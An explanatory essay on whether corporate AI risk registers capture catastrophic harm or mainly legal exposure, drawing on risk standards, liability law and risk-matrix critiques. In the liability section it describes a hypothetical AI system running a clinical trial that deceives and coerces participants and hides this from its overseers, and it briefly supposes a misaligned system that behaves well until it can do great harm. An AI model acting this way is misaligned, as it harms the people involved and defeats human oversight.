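# Do corporate AI risk registers track catastrophic harms or mainly legal exposure?

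## What a risk register records and whose losses it counts

A risk register is an organization's running list of things that could go wrong. Each entry describes one risk and gives its likelihood, its impact, the person responsible for it and how the organization plans to address it. Government agencies, banks and manufacturers keep risk registers, and a company that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) can record AI risks in the same way.

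An AI system might contribute to catastrophic harm, meaning mass deaths, many billions of dollars in damage or, at the extreme, human extinction. One possible cause is misalignment, in which the system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The system might also create legal exposure for its maker, in the form of lawsuits, fines, regulatory action and compliance costs. A single event can cause both catastrophic harm and legal exposure, and how a company defines and measures risk partly determines which of the two its board sees.

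### The anatomy of an entry

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, gives a risk register template with fictional examples. One covers ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The published entry has no figure for the risk left after the measures are taken and no review date, because the template leaves those to an optional column and a separate detailed record. The table below uses invented values for those two rows.

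| Field | What goes in it | The ransomware entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The event and its result | An attacker plants ransomware and the company's financial systems go down |
| Cause | The source of the trouble | A malicious outsider |
| Likelihood | Chance of the event, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Impact | Size of the consequences, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Inherent (or current) risk | Likelihood times impact before the new measures | About 80%, "high"; first priority of five |
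| Measures | The response and its cost | Divide up the internal network and improve backups, for $3.7 million |
| Residual risk | The same sum after the measures | Invented: 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, "low" |
| Owner | The person who answers for the risk | Jemima Daugherty, with a named deputy |
| Status and review date | Where things stand and when to look again | Open; invented: review in three months |

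The 80% is a score for sorting entries, not a probability. In the same register, the theft of a computer from the reception area scores 0.75 × 0.1, or 7.5%, and the company accepts the risk. Many companies instead use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a colour to each combination of likelihood band and impact band. Both methods have known flaws when an event is very rare and very large.

Inherent risk, strictly, is the risk with no safeguards. Quinn and colleagues prefer to score "current" risk, since most companies have already taken at least small steps to reduce a risk by the time they record it. Residual risk is what remains after the planned measures, so it depends on somebody's judgement that the measures will work.

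A full scenario also includes the conditions that allow the problem to occur and the assets it affects. In Quinn and colleagues' example, construction work cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable, the data centre loses its connection, and the financial systems become unavailable. The example does not include effects on anyone outside the company.

### How an entry reaches the board

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the company-wide process that gathers risk registers, ranks the threats to the company's objectives and reports the largest to the board. An often-cited ERM framework comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives fund. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) describes the purpose of ERM as "managing risk in creating, preserving, and realizing value". COSO describes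 the board's oversight role as helping the organisation create value and preventing its decline.

An entry usually starts in a low-level register, such as the one kept by the team that runs a single computer system. Each department above that team keeps its own register. According to Quinn and colleagues, risk officers merge similar entries, put the scores on a common scale (because one unit's "high" may be another's "moderate") and pass on the entries that matter at the next level. At the top, cybersecurity risks join legal, financial and operational ones in a single enterprise risk register. Executives then choose the most significant for a shorter risk profile, perhaps a top ten.

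Organisations commonly compare risks as different as a data breach and a wave of retirements by converting both into money. Quinn and colleagues divide the total into direct costs, the financial cost of reputational damage and the financial effect on the organisation's mission. Their sample summary for a private corporation has columns for net revenue, capital and free cash flow; for reputation with the public, regulators and partners; and for mission. For listed companies, they suggest share value and share volatility as signs of mission impact. The summary has no column for injuries or deaths outside the company.

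An entry that reaches the board may still have no effect there. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a COSO-commissioned paper based on a survey and interviews with risk leaders, opens with a fictional director who has thirty minutes to read her papers. She finds a heat map (a coloured risk matrix), a list of 25 top risks and a paragraph on how much risk the company will take, but she cannot tell what management wants her to decide. Luttenton and colleagues think this is common, and that registers and heat maps often take a great deal of effort without changing any decision.

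### Whose objectives

ISO 31000 and the COSO framework both define risk in terms of objectives, and neither definition contains the word "harm". ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The companion vocabulary, ISO's *Risk management* (2022), repeats this definition and gives its subject as the "risks faced by organizations". The COSO framework, as quoted in *Enterprise Risk Management* (2018) by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), defines risk as the possibility that something will happen to "affect the achievement of strategy and business objectives".

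ISO 14971, a standard for makers of medical devices, instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (Ziosi, Gealy et al., *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, 2025). If an infusion pump sometimes overdoses patients, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to estimate the injury to the patient. Under ISO 31000, a manufacturer whose objectives are sales and profit would count recalls, lawsuits and lost orders, and would count the injury only as far as it costs the company money.

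The fictional enterprise register in Quinn and colleagues has an entry of this kind. It describes a flaw in product quality that leads to a damaged reputation and lower sales, but doesn't include the flaw's effect on the buyer. The entry has a low likelihood and comes last of ten. A failure to comply with regulations, leading to fines, penalties and legal fees, comes fourth and has an owner in the legal department. Because the register is a teaching example, it is evidence of what the template encourages companies to record, not of what they actually record.

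COSO and WBCSD wanted companies to take social and environmental harm more seriously, but even they argue from the company's losses. Their timeline of organisations that have suffered such "impacts" includes the collapse of Rana Plaza, a factory in Bangladesh that over 25 brands had used. The collapse killed more than 1,100 workers. They also describe how the meat company JBS lost 31% of its equity value after allegations that included contaminated meat, corruption and slave labour. COSO and WBCSD conclude from the market's reactions that these are business issues. That is probably a good argument to put to a finance director, but it works only when the market reacts.

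A company's own loss is also capped at roughly what the company is worth. If a company is worth $10 billion, an accident that costs the world $10 billion and one that costs the world $10 trillion would each cost the company about $10 billion, even if courts held it liable for all the harm in both cases.

The ISO definition does not require this result, because an organisation can choose its objectives. *ISO 73, 2009 (†456)*, an entry in the terminology database of the archival research project InterPARES Trust, reproduces a note from ISO's earlier vocabulary that objectives can include health and safety or environmental goals as well as financial ones. OpenAI, for instance, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A mass-casualty event would damage that objective directly, even if no one sued. But a mission changes a register only if someone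 turns it into a scale for scoring impact, and that scale must measure effects on the mission itself rather than on something like the share price.

### AI standards that count harm to people

Two standards written for AI are broader than the general ones. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is voluntary, counts harm to people and ecosystems as well as to organisations. It also recommends that developers safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for AI management systems, requires organisations to assess how their AI could affect individuals, groups and societies, and to use the results in their risk assessments.

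Both standards therefore bring people outside the company into the risk process. Neither sets how heavily harm to them must count against an ordinary business loss, so a company could follow either one and still rank a product delay above a remote chance of mass death. Ziosi and colleagues add that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its processes as a whole, of which risk management is one part.

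Guidance for corporate risk staff tends to start with risks to the company itself. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact), prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and other failures, and describes them as threats to the reliability of operations, reporting and compliance. Partnership on AI's *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management* introduces a draft framework for assessing AI risk across a company. Partnership on AI warns of regulatory, competitive, operational and reputational impacts, though it also mentions AI's potential to "harm people and society". It suggests building the assessment into existing ERM, which would mean converting both kinds of harm into money, as described above.

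### The register, the securities filing and the safety framework

A risk register is an internal working document that managers write for each other, the risk committee and the board. It should in principle be candid, since its purpose is to help them decide where to spend money and attention. People who want to know what worries an AI company often read one of its public documents as if it were the register.

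Unlike the register, a securities filing is written for investors. US law requires a listed company to include a "risk factors" section describing the main things that could hurt an investment in the company. The register may well supply some of the content. Quinn and colleagues describe executives using enterprise risk information for these disclosures, and weighing the duty to inform outsiders against the need to keep sensitive details from competitors and attackers. Investors therefore see only a selection of the company's risk information, and a long passage on litigation fits what the law requires.

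A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they trigger. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess how much catastrophic risk their current models pose. Both are written for governments, outside researchers and the public, as well as the staff who carry out the policy. Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. They found that the frameworks mostly begin with a fixed set of catastrophic risks and set thresholds based on what a model can do, often with no explicit link to likelihood or consequences. A risk officer would have to supply estimates of both before entering such a threshold in an ordinary risk register.

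COSO and WBCSD report that the issues in companies' sustainability reports do not always match those in their risk disclosures. WBCSD member companies gave several reasons, including that long-term, uncertain risks are hard to express in monetary terms and that sustainability specialists handle them separately from the risks the rest of the company considers more significant. An AI developer's safety framework and risk register could differ in the same way if its safety team writes the framework while its finance or legal staff keep the register. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened at any AI developer.

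AI developers do not normally publish their internal risk registers, so the evidence on what they contain is indirect. Someone who read only companies' public securities filings would probably conclude that they worry about lawsuits and competitors, while someone who read only their public safety frameworks would conclude that they worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Neither source shows how the board ranks these risks against each other. Courts and investigators have opened some internal records that are closer to the register itself, at least for the companies that were investigated.

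### What counts as tracking a harm

Finding the word "safety" in a register, or even "catastrophic", settles very little. For the purposes of this question, a register tracks a harm if it meets four conditions:

- **It names the scenario.** A reader can tell what would happen and how. "AI risk" as a heading does not qualify.
- **It sizes the harm by the damage to everyone.** Deaths and losses outside the company count in full, whether or not anyone could sue.
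- **It lets the harm outrank ordinary entries.** If the scoring method always leaves a rare catastrophe below the line for the top ten, the board will not see it.
- **It ties the harm to a decision that can stop something.** Some stated signal leads a named person to halt a training run, delay a release or withdraw a product.

The last condition has support in mainstream risk management as well as AI safety. Luttenton and colleagues want risk information to come with triggers and an agreed account of what "stop, pause, or change course" would mean in practice.

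A developer might record the same danger in two ways. In one entry, it writes "misuse of our model leads to regulatory action and reputational damage", scores the risk as medium and assigns it to the legal department, which will update the terms of service. In the other, it describes a user with little training who gets working help with a pathogen, estimates how many people could die, ranks the risk on that basis and names the executive who must withhold the model if tests show that it gives such help. The first entry tracks legal exposure and the second meets all four conditions, but both could appear in the same register.

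Real entries may well fall between these two. A register might describe a pathogen scenario precisely but measure its severity by the expected fine, or rank it first without tying any decision to it. An entry for a wrongful-death lawsuit can also meet the first condition if it describes how the death would happen.

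## Theories of why registers drift toward legal protection

The managers who write a risk register may later have to explain it to a court, a regulator or a public inquiry. Several theories from accounting, sociology and law predict that they will therefore fill it with entries that protect the company and its staff. A separate argument from economics predicts that even in a candid register, a company will rank a catastrophe low if it scores the catastrophe by its own losses. Most of this work predates today's AI companies, so applying it to their registers is an inference.

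### The risk of being blamed

In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), the accounting professor Michael Power separates primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation when the error comes out. Power argues that professions, companies and governments spend a growing share of their effort on managing secondary risk, meaning protecting themselves against blame.

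The argument begins with the inquiries that follow a failure. Hardy and Maguire's *Organizing Risk* describes how these inquiries decide who produced the risk and who should have managed it better. An expert whose reasonable judgement turned out wrong can defend a completed procedure more easily than the judgement. Organisations therefore build control systems that give each risk an owner and leave documents for an auditor to check. Staff start to worry about being seen to break the procedure, and Power thinks this leaves them "increasingly distracted" from the danger itself. People then give candid opinions in private conversation, or put them in writing only in coded form with disclaimers.

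One of Power's examples is student references. Universities have made them blander over the years, so employers trust them less and pay consultants to check applicants instead. Each referee is acting sensibly, and nobody can easily fix the problem alone, because the first person to write candidly takes on a risk that everyone else avoids.

Avoiding blame and avoiding harm can also call for opposite decisions. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, at sea. According to Power, calculations showed that this was the least environmentally harmful option, but campaigners organised a boycott and Shell lost money. A manager guarding the company's reputation would have chosen a different method, even if it did more harm to the environment.

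If Power is right, every entry in an AI developer's register will have an owner, a control and a review date, but the descriptions of danger will become vaguer. Small but embarrassing events will also rank high, since Power points out that even a minor regulatory fine can badly damage a reputation. For example, a chatbot's offensive remark might get a longer entry than a scenario in which the same model helps someone make a pathogen.

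In *The artefacts of risk management*, Power (2016) applies the idea to risk registers, which he places on the boundary between managing a risk and producing a record that others can use to judge the managers. He warns that defensible audit trails may increase overall risk, but says the strength of the effect has to be studied empirically. The 2004 lecture argues from examples and doesn't measure how common the problem is.

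Some evidence suggests that the drift is avoidable. *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand* draws on seven case studies to describe how risk staff can use "highly interactive and intrusive dialogues" to bring risks into the open and rank them. Power also concedes that primary and secondary risk may be hard to separate in a company whose main asset is its reputation. An AI developer that depends on public trust has a selfish reason to prevent disasters, but its managers can still reduce their own share of the blame without making a disaster less likely.

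### Procedures that courts accept as proof

Defensive paperwork is worth producing only if it works. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explains why it often does, with a theory called legal endogeneity: the organisations that a law regulates help to decide what obeying it means. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, apply the theory to US employment discrimination law, where it runs as follows:

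1. Legislators forbid discrimination but leave it unclear what an employer must do to comply.
2. Employers create visible structures, such as an anti-discrimination policy or a grievance procedure.
3. These structures spread until they look like what any responsible employer would have, whether or not they reduce discrimination.
4. Employers' lawyers point to them in court as evidence of good faith.
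5. Judges infer from their existence that the employer did not discriminate.
6. Employers learn that the structures protect them, including the ones that don't work.

The result is symbolic compliance, meaning procedures that look like obedience to a rule without changing the conduct that the rule is about.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to infer fair treatment from the mere presence of a structure. In the 1970s and 1980s, 20% to 30% of trial court opinions relied on at least one structure without properly examining whether it worked. By 1999 the figure was over 35%.

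Krieger and colleagues then found that an employee's odds of winning anything fell by about 70% when a judge examined the employer's structure and found it adequate. The odds fell by about two-thirds when the judge accepted a structure without real scrutiny, so an untested policy helped the employer almost as much as a good one. In one case, under the employer's policy, a woman was supposed to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing. The court acknowledged this flaw but still counted the policy in the employer's favour.

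Written opinions can't show whether a policy persuaded the judge or the judge mentioned it after deciding on other grounds. Krieger and colleagues doubt that the second explanation is complete, partly because the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The data also stop in 1999 and cover only one area of law. But Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when they had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives. It is also hard to observe whether a developer took a remote catastrophe seriously, and a judge might well treat a register and a risk committee as signs that it did.

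In Edelman's account, judges are mostly sincere. Krawiec (2003) argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that some companies take advantage of them. In many areas, US law reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, and courts struggle to tell afterwards whether it worked. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore copy those signs, reduce its penalties and continue the misconduct. Honest companies have to pay for the same structures, because courts and regulators treat companies without them harshly. Krawiec thinks most managers want to obey the law, but the argument holds even if only a minority don't.

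On Edelman's account, AI developers' registers should come to resemble each other as one format becomes the accepted sign of responsibility. If Krawiec is right, outsiders could learn little from a complete and tidy register, because careful and careless developers would both have one. As a partial exception, Krieger and colleagues cite research in which employers increased the number of women and minority managers when they had tangible hiring or promotion goals and someone held them to account, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. By analogy, a register entry with a measurable limit and a consequence for breaching it is more likely to change conduct than a statement of commitment.

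### The directors' duty to monitor

US company law gives directors a more personal reason to keep records. Under the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware decision, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important risks to the board. They breach the duty if they make no such effort or consciously ignore the system they have. A shareholder can enforce the duty by suing the directors on the company's behalf.

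The leading recent case is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which concerned ice cream contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. The manufacturer, Blue Bell Creameries, had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten more in 2014, and three people died in the outbreak that followed. Chief Justice Strine (2019) reviewed the minutes of each board meeting and found no discussion of listeria until after a recall had begun in February 2015. The only earlier mention of food safety was a remark in September 2014 that a sanitation audit had gone well. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside for the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

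A lower court had dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had some monitoring and the shareholder seemed to be complaining only that it worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the complaint supported an inference that the board itself had no monitoring system. Both courts asked whether the directors had tried to monitor the risk, which is a much easier standard to meet than preventing the harm. The suit also sought to remedy the shareholders' financial loss rather than the deaths, though Strine called the loss less consequential.

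The lawyers Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019), in an article named after *Marchand v. Barnhill*, advise that board minutes should be detailed enough to show that directors received reports on matters of concern and responded to them. They cite earlier cases in which such records helped directors. In one, about a company's coal ash ponds, board presentations had described the problems and the steps taken in response, and the court refused to infer that the directors had deliberately ignored the danger.

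Directors of an AI developer could reasonably think that model safety is as central to their company as food safety was to Blue Bell. The duty of oversight therefore gives them a reason to put catastrophic risks on the agenda, which is a benefit, but much less reason to act on what they hear. A board that receives a quarterly report on pathogen risk, records a discussion, notes some safeguards and approves every release would probably have a good defence.

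The threat of liability is also modest. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes that Caremark remains "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. *Short-Changing Compliance* (2018) argues that the bad-faith standard has become too lax and proposes taking back some of directors' stock-based pay after a compliance failure. But minutes take little effort to write, so even a small chance of a lawsuit is reason enough to write them.

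### Why a company might describe the danger vaguely

The Blue Bell case also shows how written records can add to a company's legal exposure. The shareholder used a legal right to inspect the company's books before suing. The directors faced a claim because their minutes were empty, but the complaint accused two executives of knowingly disregarding the contamination, based on test results and inspectors' findings that had reached them.

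Knowing about a danger can also increase what a company owes if it loses a lawsuit, because courts sometimes add punitive damages to compensation. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that punitive damages traditionally require malice or recklessness. If a manager writes a memo that describes a danger and estimates its likelihood, then releases the product anyway, the memo could be strong evidence of recklessness.

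A company facing both pressures has a reason to document its process fully but describe the danger only in general terms. A hypothetical entry might state that the risk committee "reviewed emerging capability risks and noted ongoing mitigations". This would show that the committee met and responded, but omit that testers got working instructions for a pathogen, how likely they thought misuse was, and who wanted to delay the release. Those facts would be hidden from a future plaintiff, but also from directors who rely on the register.

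A vague entry can also hurt the company, because it may look like a cover-up if emails or former employees reveal what the testers found. The theory doesn't settle whether companies will fear vague entries more than specific ones, though experiments with mock jurors have examined part of the question and investigators have found real cases of guarded language.

### The most a company can lose

Even a company that solved all these problems and recorded its risks candidly might rank a catastrophe low, because it can't lose more than it is worth. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) worked out how this cap changes behaviour. His business example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, most of which would fall on other people, so the utility may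 build a plant it shouldn't, or spend too little on the plant's safety.

If *p* is the probability of an accident, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, then:

**expected cost to the firm = *p* × min(*H*, *A*)**

The term min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of *H* and *A*. The table applies the formula to an imaginary AI developer worth $1 trillion. All the figures are illustrative.

| Entry | Yearly chance (*p*) | Harm or judgment (*H*) | *p* × *H* | Expected cost to the firm |
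|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.1% | $50 trillion | $50 billion | At most $1 billion |
| Copyright judgment | 50% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The catastrophe is more than thirty times as large as the copyright case in total harm, but smaller in losses to the company. The $1 billion figure is a maximum because it assumes that someone will successfully sue. If the chance of that were only one in five, perhaps because victims could not trace the harm to the company or the courts had stopped functioning, the figure would fall to $200 million.

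The cap distorts safety spending as well as rankings. In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus *p* × *H*, while a company liable for every accident minimises the cost of care plus *p* × *A*. In the example, a safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would be worth $25 billion a year to the world and at most $500 million a year to the company. A safeguard that left the chance unchanged but cut the harm from $50 trillion to $2 trillion would be worth $48 billion a year to the world and nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way.

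The formula leaves out some reasons for caution. Executives may fear losing the whole company far more than an expected cost of $1 billion suggests, and Shavell notes that risk-averse parties may take extra care. A company might therefore put every threat to its survival at the top. Even then, an accounting fraud that ruined the company and killed nobody would rank alongside an accident that ruined it and killed millions. Executives also have consciences, and they and their families would be among the victims of a large enough disaster. But a scoring method that measures every harm by what it would cost the company leaves those motives out, so they don't affect the ranking.

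### Whether liability can make companies count catastrophes

Lawsuits can also make companies take account of harm to other people. If the law makes a developer pay in full for a $5 billion accident, and the developer can afford it, its legal exposure equals the harm. A register entry written by the legal department would then state the harm roughly correctly. Legal exposure is smaller than the harm when victims can't win in court, or when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

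The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), addresses the first problem by proposing strict liability for developers of the most powerful AI models, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. It would apply when a model causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, among other triggers. For an accident that causes between $1 billion in harm and the value of the developer, this could bring the company's expected cost close to the full harm. Above that, Shavell's cap still applies, because the liability arises only after the catastrophe. The bill would also make all the developers in a model's chain jointly liable, so their combined assets would be available to pay damages. In a discussion of Weil's proposal summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024), the reply to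 a similar suggestion is that sharing liability would raise the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten.

Strict liability and negligence also create different incentives for paperwork. Shavell found that the cap does less damage under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability. In the illustrative case, suppose proper care would halve the risk. It would then save the company $500 million a year in expected costs under strict liability, but the whole $1 billion under negligence. The weakness of negligence is that a court has to decide what proper care was, and Edelman and Krawiec give reasons to think it may accept a well-documented procedure in its place. A court applying strict liability does not need to consider the procedure, so a cosmetic register would be less useful as a defence.

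To get around the cap, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate, but in a way that suggests it could have been vastly worse. Companies would then pay for the risk of the largest catastrophes in advance, because nobody could collect damages after one.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and has trouble recruiting volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, it would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

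Under such a rule, a company that expected to lose this kind of case would have to put the $2 billion in its register. The entry might still be listed under "litigation", but the amount would be based on the danger to everyone. In principle, this would meet the second of the earlier conditions for tracking a harm, at least for dangers that produce near misses.

Existing law makes the punitive damages Weil proposes difficult to award. It requires malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award punitive damages at a high multiple of compensation, such as the multiple of 200 in Weil's example. Weil also acknowledges that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on harm that did not occur. He believes state courts have the power to make these changes but thinks legislation is more likely.

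Even if the law changed, the proposal would work only if near misses were common enough to make up for the risk the company ignores. The imaginary developer above counts $1 billion of a $50 billion yearly risk, so near-miss cases would have to add an expected $49 billion a year. If there were a 10% chance of a near miss each year, the award would need to be $490 billion, which a company worth $1 trillion could in theory pay. If the chance were 1%, the award would need to be $4.9 trillion, more than the company could pay. In general, near misses that end in a successful lawsuit must be at least *H*/*A* − 1 times as likely as the catastrophe, or 49 times in this example. For a harm only twice the company's value, they need only be equally likely. The proposal is therefore most promising for harms that are a few times more than the company could pay, and least promising for the very largest.

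People who misuse a model to plan attacks will probably fail, or do limited damage, many times before anyone kills millions. But a misaligned system that behaved well until it could do great harm might give no warning. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if warning shots are rare, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. He also accepts that a company might find cheap ways to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. He would therefore tie the punitive award to how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, which a jury might find very hard to judge.

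Near-miss damages could also worsen the problem of vague records. The plaintiffs in Weil's example need someone to estimate the 0.2%, and the best source might be the developer's own risk register. A candid entry could then help prove a $2 billion claim. Weil expects juries to rely on expert witnesses and on what the failure revealed. Plaintiffs would therefore not depend entirely on the company's estimate, but the company would still have a strong reason not to write one down.

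Power, writing about auditors, argued that defensive habits had become part of how organisations operate, and that changing liability law would by itself reduce them only slightly. If the same is true of AI developers, a new liability rule might change the dollar figure in the register long before it changed how frankly staff described the danger.

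## How likelihood-times-impact scoring treats rare catastrophes

Even if an AI developer's staff write candid entries and count the harm to everyone, including people outside the company, their scoring method can still leave a catastrophe near the bottom of the register. A common method rates each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiplies the two ratings. A risk rated 1 for likelihood can therefore score no more than 5 out of 25, however much harm the assessors believe it would cause.

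### A catastrophe that scores less than a complaint

*Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), a guide written for COSO, offers sample rating scales that companies can adapt. Its likelihood scale gives a 1 to "rare" events, which happen once in 100 years or less often, and a 5 to "frequent" events, which happen at least once every two years. The guide leaves the dollar amounts on its impact scale blank, so the example below assumes tenfold steps: up to $1 million is a 1, up to $10 million is a 2, and so on, with anything above $1 billion a 5.

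| | AI catastrophe | Customer complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 0.5% | 90% |
| Damage | $10 trillion | $5 million |
| Likelihood rating | 1 | 5 |
| Impact rating | 5 | 2 |
| Score | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Expected yearly loss | $50 billion | $4.5 million |

The catastrophe's expected loss is about 11,000 times the complaint's, but its score is half as large.

The complaint scores higher than the catastrophe, despite its lower expected damage, partly because the rating bands compress differences in damage far more than differences in likelihood. The complaint is 180 times as likely, which the ratings reduce to a factor of 5. The ratings also reduce the catastrophe's damage from two million times the complaint's to only 2.5 times.

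The top impact band also has no upper limit, so a $2 billion loss and human extinction would both score 5. An event in the lowest likelihood band can score at most 5 out of 25, however much damage it does, and 15 of the matrix's 25 cells score higher. On Curtis and Carey's scales, "local reputational damage" expected once every 30 years would score 6 (likelihood 3 × impact 2) and outrank a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction.

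The NIST template described earlier has no bands, but it still caps impact, which it rates anywhere from 0 to 1. If 1 stands for a loss of $1 billion or more, the catastrophe scores 0.005 × 1, or 0.5%, and the complaint scores 0.9 × 0.005, or 0.45%. The catastrophe now correctly ranks higher, but the two scores are almost equal.

Curtis and Carey themselves warn that the ratings are only "labels" and unsuitable for calculation, though they acknowledge that some companies multiply them to get a preliminary ranking. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares such ratings to places in a sports event, which give the order of the finishers but not the distances between them. Multiplying "high" by "moderate" seems reasonable only when they are written as 3 and 2, and Krisper asks what the resulting 6 would mean.

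### Adding instead of multiplying

Logarithms offer a way to score risks that differ enormously in size. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that produces it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. If *p* is the yearly chance and *H* the harm, then:

**log(*p* × *H*) = log *p* + log *H***

The sum is −2.3 + 13.0 = 10.7 for the catastrophe and −0.05 + 6.7 = 6.65 for the complaint. The difference of about four represents a factor of about 10,000, which matches the gap in expected losses.

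A company can approximate this with whole-number ratings if each rating covers a range ten times higher than the one below it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* includes an example from maritime safety guidelines, in which the assessor adds a frequency rating to a severity rating and treats the total as the logarithm of the risk.

Suppose the AI developer rates likelihood by yearly chance: 5 for 10% or more, 4 for 1–10%, 3 for 0.1–1%, 2 for 0.01–0.1%, and 1 for anything lower. It also extends the impact scale in tenfold steps, so a 5 now covers losses up to $10 billion and an 8 covers losses up to $10 trillion. The table compares this design with some partial versions of it.

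| Method | Catastrophe | Complaint | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, original scales | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 | Complaint |
| Multiply, longer impact scale only | 1 × 8 = 8 | 5 × 2 = 10 | Complaint |
| Add, original scales | 1 + 5 = 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Complaint |
| Add, tenfold bands on both scales | 3 + 8 = 11 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Catastrophe |

Multiplying the new ratings would also rank this catastrophe above the complaint, by 24 to 10. But if the catastrophe's yearly chance were 0.005%, its likelihood rating would fall to 1 and its product to 8, putting it below the complaint again, even though its expected loss would still be $500 million. Adding the ratings would rank the two correctly, with 9 for the catastrophe and 7 for the complaint.

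Levine's *Improving risk matrices* (2012) uses a hypothetical example to show that logarithmic scales separate hazards better when their risks span a wide range. The UK government's 2020 National Risk Register used a logarithmic matrix, according to *Which risk should I fix?*, a Winton Centre leaflet by the matrix's designers.

Logarithmic scoring is still coarse. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that with tenfold bands, risks in a single cell can differ by a factor of 100. And if a company counts only its own losses, which can't exceed its assets, the score leaves out most of the $10 trillion.

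### When a matrix ranks worse than chance

The best-known critique of risk matrices is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox, a risk analyst, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If more severe risks tend to be less frequent, a matrix can rank them less accurately than random guessing would.

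Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the conditions for this result. They divide the frequency and severity scales each into a high half and a low half. A risk that is high on both is rated "high", a risk that is low on both is rated "low", and the rest are rated "medium". All the risks lie on a line where frequency equals a constant *z* minus severity.

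For example, let *z* be 0.75 and divide each scale at 0.5. An event with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65, so the matrix rates it "medium", although its risk is only 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. An event with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.4, so the matrix rates it "low", although its risk is 0.14. Every "medium" event on the line has a smaller risk than every "low" one, so the matrix ranks all of these pairs in the wrong order, whereas random guessing would get about half of them right.

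Real risks don't fall on a perfect line, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect frequency to commonly fall as severity rises, because organisations have already worked to make the most serious hazards rarer. They tested the problem on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was strongly negative, at −0.81. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix still correctly ranked the "medium" infections above the "low" ones. The error Cox had predicted appeared only after they added four invented data points, and they concluded that its practical scope in this case was limited. None of the infections came close to a catastrophe with trillions of dollars in damage, so the test provides little evidence about registers that include one.

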